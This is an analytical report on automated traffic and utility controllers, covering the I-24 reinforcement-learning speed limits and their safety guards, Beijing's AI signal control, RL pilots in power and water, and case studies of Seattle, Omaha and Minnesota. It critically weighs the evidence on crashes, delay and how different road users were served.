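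The researchers trained the policy in a simulator on a 7-mile stretch with eight controllers. Traffic was heavy for the first hour of each run and half as heavy for the second, and they assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. Training took about 12.5 hours on an ordinary computer. They tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 gantries, where it did 58.6% better on mobility, measured by queue length, than the rules then running on I-24.

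### Rules around the policy

The reward only discourages a bad sequence of speed limits, so the engineers added rules to prevent one. The federal manual on traffic signs allows the limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next where traffic is slowing. The software enforces this with action masking. Before the policy chooses a limit, the software removes every option more than 10 mph above the limit downstream. If the next gantry shows 30 mph, the policy can choose only 30 or 40.

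The remaining guards act after the policy has chosen a speed limit. One keeps the limit close to the speed of traffic. If the policy picks 30 while cars are doing 43, the guard rounds their speed up and posts 50, or 40 if the next gantry shows 30. It makes a similar correction when the policy picks 70 on a crowded road. The traffic management center required this guard so that the limits would be easy to explain to drivers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out more exotic ways of breaking up stop-and-go waves.

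Another guard caps the speed limit at the legal maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph on some stretches. Operators can lower this maximum for roadworks. The last guard removes "bounces", where a sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbors. For example, 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50. The state's traffic management software then checks the limits again and posts them. Unlike the runtime shields in the previous section, none of these guards predicts traffic, so an engineer can check them on paper.

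The policy and its guards made about 35 million decisions on 28 million trips in the first six months. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* puts the first year at 70 million decisions and 55 million trips. Both accounts report that the policy needed no correction up to 98% of the time, but that figure needs some unpacking:

| Share of decisions the guards left alone | Westbound | Eastbound |
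| --- | --- | --- |
| All gantries | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Without gantries that have a lower legal maximum | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Without those gantries, rush hour only | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The difference between the first two rows is harmless, because the guard is only lowering the policy's choice of 70 on an open road to the legal maximum. The last row matters more. The signs are needed most at rush hour, when the guards change about one eastbound decision in seven, whereas on an empty road at night the right choice is nearly always 70. The percentages count a decision as unaltered even if action masking had already removed the forbidden options.

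Before the policy controlled the signs, it ran on live sensor data so engineers could see what it would have done. Each new version runs this way for about a month and then goes through acceptance tests with the state. These checks don't depend on drivers complaining. By December 2024 the system had been through 16 software releases.

Public documents differ on whether the policy still learns. Zhang and colleagues describe deploying a finished policy from the simulator. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) says the wider system is "now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs". If the policy changes while in service, earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

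### Better warnings

The clearest evidence for learning concerns warnings. On a 4.2-mile stretch of the highway, 276 cameras track individual vehicles. Using recordings from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, Zhang and colleagues simulated cars driving through the westbound traffic, with a new car starting every 15 seconds in each lane. If a car dropped below 30 mph before the next gantry, the last sign it passed should have shown 30.

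The learned policy gave that warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older rules, which ran in the background on the same data. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. The results hardly varied by lane. The comparison of warnings is fair, but the measure favors the learned policy because its reward penalized showing anything but 30 in slow traffic.

The researchers also scored the learned policy against the roadside radar data it uses as input, and it appeared to give 98.0% of the warnings it should have. An agency that used the same radar to check the controller would have concluded that it missed 2% of slowdowns, but the camera data show that it missed more than 11%. Feeding the policy camera data instead of radar would have raised its true score to 94.0%, so the radar accounts for much of the error.

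The learned policy also reacts sooner than the rules. In radar records from January to June 2024, the researchers identified 546 sudden jams of the kind caused by a crash or a stalled car. The rules took an average of 2.15 minutes to lower the speed limit after a jam began. The learned policy cut that delay by 75%, to less than a minute. The traffic management center's records of such events lagged by more than nine minutes, and some of its staff now treat an unexpected change in the signs as a hint to check the cameras.

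A warning helps only if drivers respond to it. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a University of Tennessee study sponsored by the state's transportation department, compared traffic speeds with posted limits from September 2023 to April 2024. Traffic in the slow lane nearly always kept to the limit. Compliance was lowest in the fast lane, especially on the morning commute into Nashville. Most of those months came before the learned policy was introduced, and slow traffic can count as compliant simply because it has no room to speed.

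### The 26% fall in crashes

Zhang and colleagues also report that the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, and grouped crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a lowered limit at the time. For the year before, they worked out when the signs would have shown a lowered limit.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
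| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise, though the total number of crashes hardly changed. The calculation has a reasonable basis, because signs showing the normal limit can't prevent crashes, so crashes at those times may indicate what would have happened without the system. Traffic on I-24 grew by 6.6%, and crashes on two nearby highways rose by about 9% and 19%. If crashes with the signs active had also risen by 12%, there would have been 20.7 a month, and the actual 15.8 is 24% below that. But crashes in a queue and crashes on an open road have different causes, so they might not have grown at the same rate.

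Even if the 26% were exact, it would measure the effect of the signs without showing how much learning added. The learned policy controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of the "after" year. Older rules controlled them for the rest, and the researchers pooled all the months to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation split the results by phase and compared each phase with the same dates in earlier years. The AI system in the table is the software that sets the limits and advises operators. At first it used fixed rules.

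| Phase | Primary crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Westbound travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs live, before the AI system (June–Sept. 2023) | −18% | 6 → 4 | +3% |
| AI system with fixed rules (Sept. 2023–Feb. 2024) | −1% | 14 → 17 | +2% |
| Learned policy (March–Dec. 2024) | −16% | 27 → 30 | +7% |

Results under the learned policy look much better than in the phase just before it, but no better than in the first summer, when there was no learning. Rear-end crashes fell most under the learned policy, by 23% compared with 17% in the first phase. The seasons differed, traffic was growing and drivers were still getting used to the signs, so these figures can't isolate the policy's effect from that of other changes.

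The estimated cost of crashes rose by 14%, or $32 million, in the learned phase. The department attributes the rise mainly to serious injuries, but that explanation doesn't fit its own unit costs. At those costs, three more serious-injury crashes and one fewer fatal crash would have lowered the total by about $9 million. The estimate may be based on the number of injured people instead of crashes, or the number of less severe injuries may have risen.

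Gu and Han used other Nashville highways to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14% below the prediction and sideswipes 3% below. The evaluation also reports an 18% fall in serious-injury crashes, but its table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.3, which would be a 16% rise. The two figures are consistent only if the 34 should be 24. Secondary crashes, which happen in the queue behind an earlier crash, were 18% lower in the two years after the launch than in the two years before. Zhang and colleagues compared one year on each side and found a much larger fall of 50%.

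Much of this uncertainty comes from the crash records. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation, 36% of all the crashes observed in about five months of daytime and evening highway camera footage were missing from both the traffic center's records and the police-based database. The traffic center also logged a larger share of events after the system started, which would make a real improvement look smaller.

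Speed-limit signs can also reduce crashes without RL. A Belgian study cited by Zhang and colleagues found 18% fewer injury crashes and 20% fewer rear-end collisions after signs were installed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 22% lower rate of fatal and injury crashes in Virginia. It describes the algorithm as proactive, which doesn't establish that the algorithm learned.

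Alternating the learned policy and the older rules from week to week would test the learned policy directly. Tennessee chose not to switch the system off for an evaluation because it did not want to deprive drivers of the benefits. That is a good reason to keep the signs on, and they would stay on throughout this test.

### Who lost time, and what happened off the highway

The signs that made queues safer may also have made some trips longer. Gu and Han found that delay per mile at rush hour rose by 41% westbound, toward Nashville, and by 10% eastbound. Congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they think is probably because cautious settings lower the speed limits before the rush begins. Traffic also grew, so the signs don't account for all of the change. Before the signs, westbound rush-hour trips were getting about three minutes longer every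 year. They reached 32.5 minutes in the first year of operation, then fell to 31.4 in the second, which began four months after the learned policy took over. Gu and Han attribute the drop to drivers' growing familiarity with the signs, but the policy could have contributed.

The change was uneven along the road. Westbound delay rose between Briley Parkway and Waldron Road but fell between Waldron Road and Sam Ridley Parkway. Crashes fell between Briley Parkway and Bell Road but rose on the next stretch, toward Old Hickory Boulevard. Total delay for commercial vehicles rose by about 85% from the year starting in July 2022 to the year starting in July 2023, compared with 7% for passenger cars. Part of that increase is probably noise, since eastbound commercial delay had dropped by more than a third the year before.

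The two evaluations also disagree on whether the project saved time. The Tennessee Department of Transportation counts $1.6 million a year in reduced delay and estimates benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent. Gu and Han found that delay had increased, so they counted no time savings. They also used a shorter lifespan and a higher discount rate, and estimated benefits of $1.13 per dollar. Both estimates cover the whole project, including the gantries and road equipment, and neither gives a separate value for the learning.

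Neither evaluation measured whether the speed limits pushed traffic onto local streets. The state had planned to track how much of nearby main streets' capacity was in use, but dropped the measure because of data problems. Gu and Han studied crashes at 127 signalized intersections near the highway, but they were evaluating a signal upgrade from 2019 and 2020, and they ended the comparison in 2022 to keep the speed-limit signs from affecting it.

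This leaves room for the scope error that Pan and colleagues described. The policy trained on a model of the highway and its ramps, so it is unlikely to have learned to divert drivers from the highway. But when a driver leaves I-24 for Murfreesboro Pike, traffic on the highway speeds up a little and the reward goes up. Someone living on the Pike would see more traffic and have no reason to connect it with a speed limit on the interstate.

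The system appears to be still running in 2026, but public sources don't settle whether the learned policy still controls the signs. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's project page, *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, says staff are managing the corridor and working to launch the system for the parallel main roads, but it does not mention the learned policy. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* summarized the results under a headline crediting the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes. That figure covers only crashes that happened while the signs were active, in a year when fixed rules controlled them most of the time.

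### Beijing's signals

Beijing uses AI to control traffic signals in several districts. In Chaoyang, a system has taken over 62 intersections since June 2026, mostly along Chaoyang Road and in the Wangjing area. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), whose headline calls the system an "AI traffic officer", quotes the supplier's account of five cooperating software agents that coordinate, diagnose, optimize, control and evaluate. The system takes in data from navigation apps and roadside video, checks for more than 30 kinds of traffic event, generates a timing plan and sends it to the signals. It completes a round of checks every 15 to 20 minutes. Police officers used to do this work junction by junction.

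In Haidian, 19 intersections use a different system. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), the system uses roadside sensors to build a three-dimensional picture of the traffic. A large AI model then analyzes flows and queues and can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. When traffic is congested, the system lengthens green lights by 1 to 15 seconds.

Neither account mentions RL. An "agent" can be a program that calls a language model or a conventional optimizer, and choosing among 200 plans doesn't require RL. Either system might contain RL, but without a source for that, both are better described as AI-based signal control.

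The published results cover vehicles. In Chaoyang, delay at the main junctions fell by 15% or more on average, and stops along the main road fell by 25.2% after the system began coordinating green lights. Outside rush hour, a driver going the length of Chaoyang Road and back now stops seven or eight times at its 58 signals, down from 18 or 19. At 13 of the Haidian intersections, speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%.

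These are large improvements for drivers, if the comparison periods were similar. They do not show that AI does better than older adaptive control, because the Haidian account compares its system with fixed timing, which SCOOT improved on decades ago.

The two reports also give no waiting times for drivers on side streets, pedestrians or cyclists, who are the most likely to lose out. Coordinated greens favor drivers on the main road, so a driver waiting to cross Chaoyang Road could face a longer red even as drivers along it stop less often. An official in Haidian says that the cameras there capture pedestrians as well as vehicles, so the data to measure pedestrians' waits may already exist. These cameras also track individual vehicles from one view to the next to enforce traffic law, and a congestion index doesn't include that effect on road users either.

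### Power and water

On I-24, the policy's speed limits reach the signs without an operator approving each one, which engineers call closed-loop control. The nearest cases in power and water do not have this level of automation. Software can also give advice, which a person accepts or rejects, or compute settings for recorded or simulated conditions without sending them to the equipment. The I-24 policy ran in an open loop at the start of 2024, computing speed limits that no driver saw.

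One of the closest cases to real service is a prototype in the State Grid company's control center in Jiangsu province, China. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe it in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control*. They used RL to train it to keep voltages within range and reduce the electricity lost in the lines, without overloading any line. It exchanged data with the center's management software every five minutes. The reported results are calculations, based on snapshots of the real grid, of what the prototype's settings would have done. They don't show how customers' supply changed, or that the prototype operated equipment on its own.

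The ISO New England voltage test described earlier was further from real service, since it ran only in a computer model. AI can also assist dispatch by advising operators, as van der Sar and colleagues envisage for grid layouts. The operator's judgment is then the main safeguard, and the policy's performance in simulation is little evidence of how often people will catch its mistakes.

At water treatment plants, RL methods have started with prediction. In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) used them to forecast sensor readings at a drinking-water plant, and found that a predictor that kept learning from new data did better than one trained only on old records. They present this as a step toward automating treatment. The program did not choose chemical doses, and a good forecast of how cloudy the water will be doesn't show that a policy would dose it safely.

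A practical reason to expect learned controllers on roads first is that drivers can ignore a sign that makes no sense. The I-24 policy acts through drivers, and its designers assumed that most of them would ignore such a sign. A household can't ignore a wrong chemical dose in its water, and may be unable to detect it.

| System | Method | Stated objective | Safeguards | Published measures | Results by neighborhood or type of road user |
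| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-24 speed limits, closed loop | RL, trained in simulation | Match slow traffic, lower limits in steps, keep speeds up | Action masking; guards for traffic speed, legal maximum and bounces | Warnings, response time, crashes, delay | Cars and commercial vehicles, lanes and highway segments; no neighborhoods |
| Chaoyang signals, 62 intersections | Five software agents; RL not stated | Less congestion, fewer stops | None described | Junction delay, stops on the main road | None |
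| Haidian signals, 19 intersections | Large AI model that generates timing plans; RL not stated | Fit green times to traffic | None described | Vehicle speed, congestion index | None |
| Jiangsu voltage control, control-center prototype | RL | Voltages in range, lower losses | Limits on line loads | Calculations on grid snapshots | None by neighborhood |
| ISO New England voltage control, computer model | RL | Voltages in range | No live equipment | Trials in which voltages returned to range | None by neighborhood |
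| Drinking-water plant, prediction only | RL-based prediction | Forecast sensor readings | No control of equipment | Prediction error | None by neighborhood |

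## Case reports from Seattle, Omaha and Minnesota

Engineers wrote the rules for the traffic signals in Seattle and Omaha and for the ramp meters in Minnesota, and none of these controllers learned. The three cases are evidence of what happens after a real agency automates a narrow objective.

### Mercer Street, Seattle

Around April 1, 2017, the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) put the signals on Mercer Street and the parallel Roy and Valley Streets, in the north of central Seattle, under SCOOT, the adaptive system that minimizes predicted vehicle delays and stops. According to the local news site The Urbanist, SDOT's project page gave the objective as "to keep people driving moving".

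*Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (Ostrow, 2017) describes walk signals that ended early or failed to appear for two or more cycles, and waits of more than three minutes to cross the street. A 68-year-old resident who could no longer cross in time first thought her own walking was the problem. Campaigners filmed a blind man crossing against the light.

The city answered its critics in an SDOT blog post, *Adapting to Mercer Street*. SCOOT had detectors for cars, buses and bicycles, but it could register pedestrians only if they pressed a button, and the button at Roy Street and 3rd Avenue North was missing. Anyone who didn't press a button was like the uncounted pedestrians in the theory section, for whom the best interval between their greens is infinite.

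SDOT had a reasonable argument for requiring the button. A few side-street cars can clear a junction quickly, but a walk signal has to give a person enough time to cross. On a hypothetical 84-foot crossing, someone walking at 3.5 feet per second needs 24 seconds. Stopping the main road that long in every cycle, even when nobody is waiting, would slow every other kind of traffic, including, as SDOT pointed out, pedestrians crossing the adjacent streets. SDOT also said that people now had more but shorter chances to cross Mercer, and that anyone who pressed the button still got the minimum time needed.

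Ostrow, citing SDOT's figures, reports that eastbound trips became 18 seconds shorter in the morning and 2.7 minutes shorter in the evening, while the average westbound trip became longer. SDOT's evaluation did not measure pedestrians' waits, so nobody could weigh the time drivers saved against the time pedestrians lost. The three-minute waits come from critics' observations, with no comparable figures from before the change.

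On May 30, three neighborhood groups led 35 people, including SDOT's director and the city traffic engineer, on a walking tour of the corridor. At 1st Avenue North, the signal skipped several cycles while the group waited to cross Mercer. SDOT said afterwards it was willing to lengthen walk times, stop the signals from skipping walk phases, and include pedestrian delay in future evaluations. It did not clearly agree to walk signals that appear without a button press.

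In July, SDOT lengthened the walk signal at six intersections, from 7 seconds to 15 at three of them and from 7 to 40 at the others. SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* reports no negative effect on travel times along Mercer over the next two weeks, because the extra seconds were for crossing the side streets while traffic on Mercer had a green light anyway. The short walk signals had made pedestrians wait with little benefit to drivers, except perhaps those turning across the crosswalk.

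Crossing Mercer itself involves a trade-off, and the improvement there was smaller. SDOT shortened the signal cycle in the Uptown area by 12 seconds, which saves a pedestrian about 6 seconds on average if the walk signal appears in every cycle.

### From one street to a citywide policy

The dispute moved to the city budget in the fall of 2018. The Urbanist reported that the mayor proposed raising spending on traffic technology, including some adaptive signals, from $2.8 million that year to $6.8 million in 2020. A campaign led by Seattle Neighborhood Greenways called for the money to come with a condition that the city stop expanding adaptive signals until they could give priority to people walking, cycling and using transit.

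It listed the Seattle Pedestrian Advisory Board among its allies. The council resolution quoted in the board's *SPAB Monthly Meeting Agenda* (2018) entitles the board to advise the council, the mayor and every city office on matters that affect pedestrians, and to contribute to the city's planning. Individual pedestrians could complain about waiting at a red light, but they had no such formal role.

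In November the council adopted the condition. It controlled the money, while the advisory board could only make recommendations. Packer (2018), in *Transportation Budget Sails Through City Council with Only Minor Tweaks*, reports that SDOT could not go ahead with more adaptive systems until it presented a plan to detect people who walk, cycle or take transit and serve them better.

SDOT's *We've updated our traffic signal policy* set out a broader policy in 2021. The policy set maximum cycle lengths for each type of street and lowered the assumed walking speed to between 2.5 and 3 feet per second, which would raise the crossing time in the 84-foot example from 24 seconds to between 28 and 34. SDOT also planned to make about two-thirds of the city's walk signals automatic. An advisory group with members from the pedestrian, bicycle, transit and freight boards helped shape the policy, and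 SDOT credits the group with extending automatic walk signals to more places than the department first proposed.

By October 2025 the city's policy gave priority to "pedestrian recall", in which a walk signal comes on with every vehicle green whether or not anyone presses a button, according to SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025). The project's final report, *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (2025), credits recall with more consistent crossings and fewer safety conflicts than a system that detects pedestrians and responds to them. But according to the same report, the project couldn't measure pedestrian delay or conflicts with vehicles for its detection system, so the claim about conflicts is weak. The claim about consistency doesn't depend on those measurements, because recall provides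 a walk signal in every cycle without having to detect anyone.

Seattle has since piloted a newer adaptive system at six signals in the University District, where it cut average vehicle travel times by 11% southbound and 6% northbound. SDOT's summary of the pilot covers vehicle travel times and reliability but not pedestrians' waits, although the department had said eight years earlier that it was willing to include pedestrians in its evaluations.

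### Dodge Street and 84th Street, Omaha

Seattle's signals helped some drivers, but an adaptive system in Omaha, Nebraska, lengthened trips on the main roads it was supposed to speed up and on many of the side streets.

The city installed the system in June 2019 at 9 intersections on Dodge Street, its busiest corridor, and 22 on 84th Street. The supplier adjusted it after poor early results, and the revised version started in January 2020. The city then switched it off for the first week of February to provide a baseline. Sharma, Poddar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor*, compared that week with the weeks after the system came back on.

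The average westbound trip on the Dodge Street corridor, measured by Bluetooth readers at each end, rose from 4.8 minutes to 5.7. Between 5 and 6 p.m., it rose from 5.1 minutes to 8.5. The average eastbound trip rose from 4.9 minutes to 5.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 84th Street, test drives took longer in most periods, though southbound trips in the evening peak took 15% less time. The baseline covered only one week, so unusual weather or traffic could have affected the comparison, which the pandemic ended in mid-March.

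Sharma and colleagues also estimated how long side-street drivers waited, using stop-line detectors that record each vehicle's departure to a tenth of a second. The published accounts of the result conflict. According to the executive summary, the revised system reduced side-street delay at most intersections during peak periods. According to the results chapter, which breaks the data down by time of day, delay rose on the side streets of Dodge Street at most times except the evening peak, and at most 84th Street intersections throughout the day until evening. The abstract and conclusion agree with the results chapter, so longer side-street delay is the better-supported finding.

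At Dodge and 74th Street, the wait per vehicle was very long early in the morning, when the side street had few cars. Sharma and colleagues attribute the long waits to the low traffic. This matches the pattern in the theory section, where vehicles on the quieter street waited longer.

Omaha eventually shut down adaptive control on Dodge Street during the evening peak, when the main road was performing worst, because the system handled heavy traffic so badly. This was the only part of the day when side-street drivers had generally not lost time. The evaluation reports no similar shutdown for the hours when side-street drivers also waited longer.

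City staff reported that they seldom had to intervene for lane closures or incidents, that few drivers failed to get through on the first green, and that signal cycles became shorter when traffic fell during the lockdown. But they found it hard to understand how the system chose its offsets, the timing of each green relative to the next intersection. They also noted that public complaints had not increased. The system lengthened most trips, but an agency that relied on complaints would have had no reason to investigate it. The evaluation covered only vehicles, so it doesn't show whether pedestrians crossing Dodge Street also waited longer.

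### Minnesota's ramp meters

A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a freeway entrance that lets cars in one or two at a time. This makes merging safer and keeps freeway traffic below the level at which it jams, but much of the delay moves to the ramp.

In a hypothetical example, a freeway bottleneck can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour. The freeway is already carrying 3,600 an hour at a ramp where another 600 an hour want to enter. The meter lets in 400 an hour, so the freeway keeps moving and the ramp queue grows by 200 cars an hour. After half an hour, the queue has 100 cars, and the last driver will wait 15 minutes.

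By 2000 the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) had about 430 ramp meters around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, and some drivers had waited at them for 20 minutes or more. Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014), by the transport researcher David Levinson, recounts that the engineers did not regard ramp delay as an important measure. They reasoned that if more cars used the freeway at higher speeds, total delay must be falling. In 1999 the chief ramp-meter engineer told a newspaper that drivers with no faster route should "change jobs or change houses".

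State senator Dick Day campaigned to turn the meters off. He came from Owatonna, outside the metered area, so many of his constituents who drove to the cities would presumably have joined the freeway before the first meter and benefited from other drivers' waits. State legislators had proposed a study of the meters in 1997 and a one-month shutdown in 1999. The Minnesota Legislature's *Laws of Minnesota for 2000* (2000) ordered MnDOT to set every meter to flashing yellow temporarily and to report the effects on traffic and safety by February 1, 2001.

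A team of consultants ran the official study, Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001). They collected data for five weeks with the meters on. MnDOT then turned the meters off from October 16 to December 8, 2000, and the team left out the first week to let drivers adjust. They measured traffic on four freeway corridors and some parallel main roads, and surveyed 1,500 travelers by telephone.

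| Measure at peak times | Effect of turning the meters off |
| --- | --- |
| Average wait at a metered ramp | From 2.3 minutes to almost none |
| Freeway travel time over about nine miles | +22% (2.5 minutes) |
| Unpredictability of freeway travel time | +91% |
| Traffic the freeways carried | −14% |
| Crashes, adjusted for season | +26% |

The crash figure depends heavily on the seasonal adjustment. Crashes on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476, but the consultants expected 377 even with no change to the meters, because the days were getting shorter and the weather worse. Even so, sideswipes tripled, which makes sense when groups of cars merge at once.

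The consultants estimated that the meters were worth $40 million a year to travelers. Only about $250,000 of that came from shorter average travel times. More predictable trips accounted for $25 million and fewer crashes for $18 million. An estimated increase in fuel use offset part of the gain. The $250,000 is probably too low, because the calculation left out time saved on longer trips that began beyond the test corridors. Still, for ordinary travel within the corridors, longer waits for people on the ramps offset most of the time saved by people on the freeway.

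### Long trips and short ones

Many freeway drivers did not have to wait at a ramp meter. Only 54% of peak-period travelers in the test corridors regularly encountered a working meter. The rest entered the freeway outside the metered area, used a carpool bypass lane, or passed a meter that was flashing yellow.

At the study's average saving of 2.5 minutes per nine miles, a driver who waited the average 2.3 minutes at the ramp would break even after about 8 miles. A driver who waited ten minutes would need to travel 36 miles. Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, also found that the meters favored longer trips, using afternoon traffic data from the shutdown. On Highway 169, the meters helped drivers who traveled more than three exits and hurt those who traveled three or fewer.

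Opinions in the official survey followed the same pattern. People with the longest trips, who started farthest from the city center, were the most likely to think traffic had become worse without the meters and the least likely to want them to stay off.

Zhang and Levinson, in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, traced the unfairness to the objective. They write that minimizing total travel time gives the most efficient metering and the least equitable. They proposed minimizing a weighted total instead, which under certain assumptions amounts to giving ramp delay a weight that is not proportional to its length. As a simple illustration, suppose each wait is squared. One driver who waits 10 minutes then adds 100 to the total, while ten drivers who wait 1 minute each add only 10, so minimizing the total strongly favors the ten short waits over the single long one.

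The problem extends beyond Minnesota and the 1990s. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026) report that conventional metering still often divides delay very unevenly between ramps, and they propose a controller that shares information between neighboring ramps to spread the delay more evenly.

### Four minutes at most

Support for leaving the meters off stayed at about 20% among corridor users during the test, but support for returning to the old settings fell from about 20% to 10%. Around 70% wanted the meters back with changes, most commonly shorter waits. Cambridge Systematics recommended balancing freeway efficiency against the ramp queues the public would accept.

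MnDOT turned the meters back on in December 2000 at their fastest rate. MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* describes a system, introduced in 2002, that monitors the queues and limits waits to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways. MnDOT's *Ramp meters* still lists these limits among its goals, which now cover 433 ramp meters.

Limiting ramp waits in this way can worsen freeway traffic. In the example above, the ramp queue reaches 27 cars after 8 minutes, and the next driver would wait four minutes. From then on, the meter has to let cars in about as fast as they arrive, and the bottleneck receives 200 vehicles an hour more than it can carry. Actual freeway speeds also fell by 5% to 10% between 2000 and 2001, when the meters were running faster, according to USDOT, the federal transportation department. *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control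 Strategy* reports that the limit on waits also held back freeway performance under the 2002 system.

Some of that loss came from the method, not the limit. In a later field test that USDOT summarizes, a new metering strategy improved traffic on both the freeway and the ramps compared with the 2002 system. The public seems to have accepted the trade-off. USDOT's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that, on the test corridors, support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% in 2000 to about 14% in 2001.

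### Who noticed, and what they could do

| | Seattle | Omaha | Minnesota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agency neglected | Pedestrians who did not press a button | Side-street delay, outside the evaluation | Waits on the ramps |
| Who noticed | Residents and neighborhood groups | The city and university evaluators | Commuters, a newspaper and a state senator |
| Power to change it | Formal advice to the city; the council's control of the budget | The city's control of its own signals | A state law |
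| Time to a correction | 3 months for longer walk times, 4 years for a new signal policy | Under 2 years for the evening shutdown; none reported for side streets | About 5 years from the first bill to the four-minute limit |

In Seattle and Minnesota, the people who lost time got a lasting change only after an organized body with some formal power took up their case. Seattle's fastest correction was also the one that caused drivers no measurable delay. Changes that required somebody to give up time, as on the ramps, took years.

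These cases don't show how common such problems are. They came to light because neighbors organized, a legislature intervened or a transportation department paid for an evaluation, and problems on a street where none of that happened would go unreported. Mercer Street runs past major employers and had several active neighborhood groups. The same signals in a place without them might have kept skipping pedestrians for much longer. The three cases also don't prove that formal standing caused the corrections, since SDOT's staff might have eventually changed the policy as the city's priorities shifted.

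### Switching a controller off as a test

In both Minnesota's shutdown and Omaha's week in February, the agency turned the controller off, ran a safe substitute, and measured the difference for everyone who passed the instruments. This method doesn't rely on complaints, so it includes people who don't know that a controller exists. It also doesn't require anyone to understand how the controller makes its decisions, so it would work equally well on a neural network, though the agency would need to repeat the test if the network were retrained.

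Other agencies have tested adaptive signals this way. FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* reports that in Mesa, Arizona, trips were somewhat more reliable with ordinary coordinated timing than with the adaptive system on two of six pairs of routes, and the difference was negligible on the other four. In Mayport, Florida, a study for the state's transportation department (FDOT) compared traffic conditions with the system on and off, including queues on minor streets.

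Switching off a controller to test it can do harm. Minnesota's freeways had about 100 more crashes than the consultants expected during the period they studied with the meters off. MnDOT's engineers had predicted a catastrophe, and Levinson writes that the shutdown lasted longer because none occurred, but 100 extra crashes is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of information. Traffic signals usually have a better substitute than no control at all, such as the fixed timing plan that Omaha went back to. The week without the adaptive system there seems to have saved most drivers time.

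Minnesota also tested only two settings, the old meters and no meters. The results strongly supported having meters, but most of the public wanted something in between. Running the meters for a few weeks with a four-minute limit on waits would have shown how much freeway traffic worsened when waits were shorter, probably with fewer crashes than a full shutdown.

The result also depends on where the agency measures. If Seattle had switched SCOOT off for a month and measured only travel times along Mercer, it would have learned how much time drivers gained or lost, but not how the change affected people waiting to cross.

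## Measured differences in service between neighborhoods

In February 2013, Seattle Neighborhood Greenways asked eight public-health students to study how hard it was to cross Rainier Avenue South. The students also tested whether signals favor drivers more in poorer neighborhoods. Their report, *Crossing Rainier Avenue* (Bronnum, Brundage and colleagues, 2013), compares four intersections on Rainier, in Columbia City and Rainier Beach, with two on Market Street in Ballard. The two streets carry similar traffic. Median household income was about $46,000 to $48,000 in the Rainier neighborhoods, where most residents were not white, and $72,000 in Ballard, where 85% were white.

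Over three days, the students made 402 observations of how long the first pedestrian to arrive waited for a walk signal and how long the signal then allowed for crossing.

| Intersection | Length of crosswalk | Time to cross | Walking speed needed | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24th and Market, Ballard | 48 ft | 17 s | 2.8 ft/s | 43 s |
| 22nd and Market, Ballard | 52 ft | 27 s | 2.0 ft/s | 53 s |
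| Alaska and Rainier, Columbia City | 79 ft | 21 s | 3.9 ft/s | 55 s |
| Edmunds and Rainier, Columbia City | 58 ft | 19 s | 3.1 ft/s | 48 s |
| Henderson and Rainier, Rainier Beach | 57 ft | 17 s | 3.4 ft/s | 51 s |
| 51st and Rainier, Rainier Beach | 66 ft | 18 s | 3.6 ft/s | 46 s |

Waits were about 49 seconds in Ballard and 50 on Rainier. Pedestrians in Ballard had significantly more time to cross, but most of that difference came from 22nd and Market, the only five-way intersection of the six. The other Ballard signal gave people no more time than most of the signals on Rainier. Rainier is wider, though, so people there still had to walk faster.

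At two of the Rainier intersections, pedestrians had to walk faster than 3.5 feet per second, the speed Washington State's standard has assumed since 2011. The city's signal-timing manager told the students that it was updating intersections case by case and had not reached them all. A backlog could produce this gap without anyone intending to favor drivers, although someone still chooses which intersections to update first.

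The comparison of neighborhoods is weaker than 402 observations would suggest because it rests on six intersections, which were not chosen at random. Timing the same signal a hundred times reveals little about other signals. The similar waits also don't prove equal treatment, since individual waits varied so much that a true gap of five seconds in either direction would fit the data.

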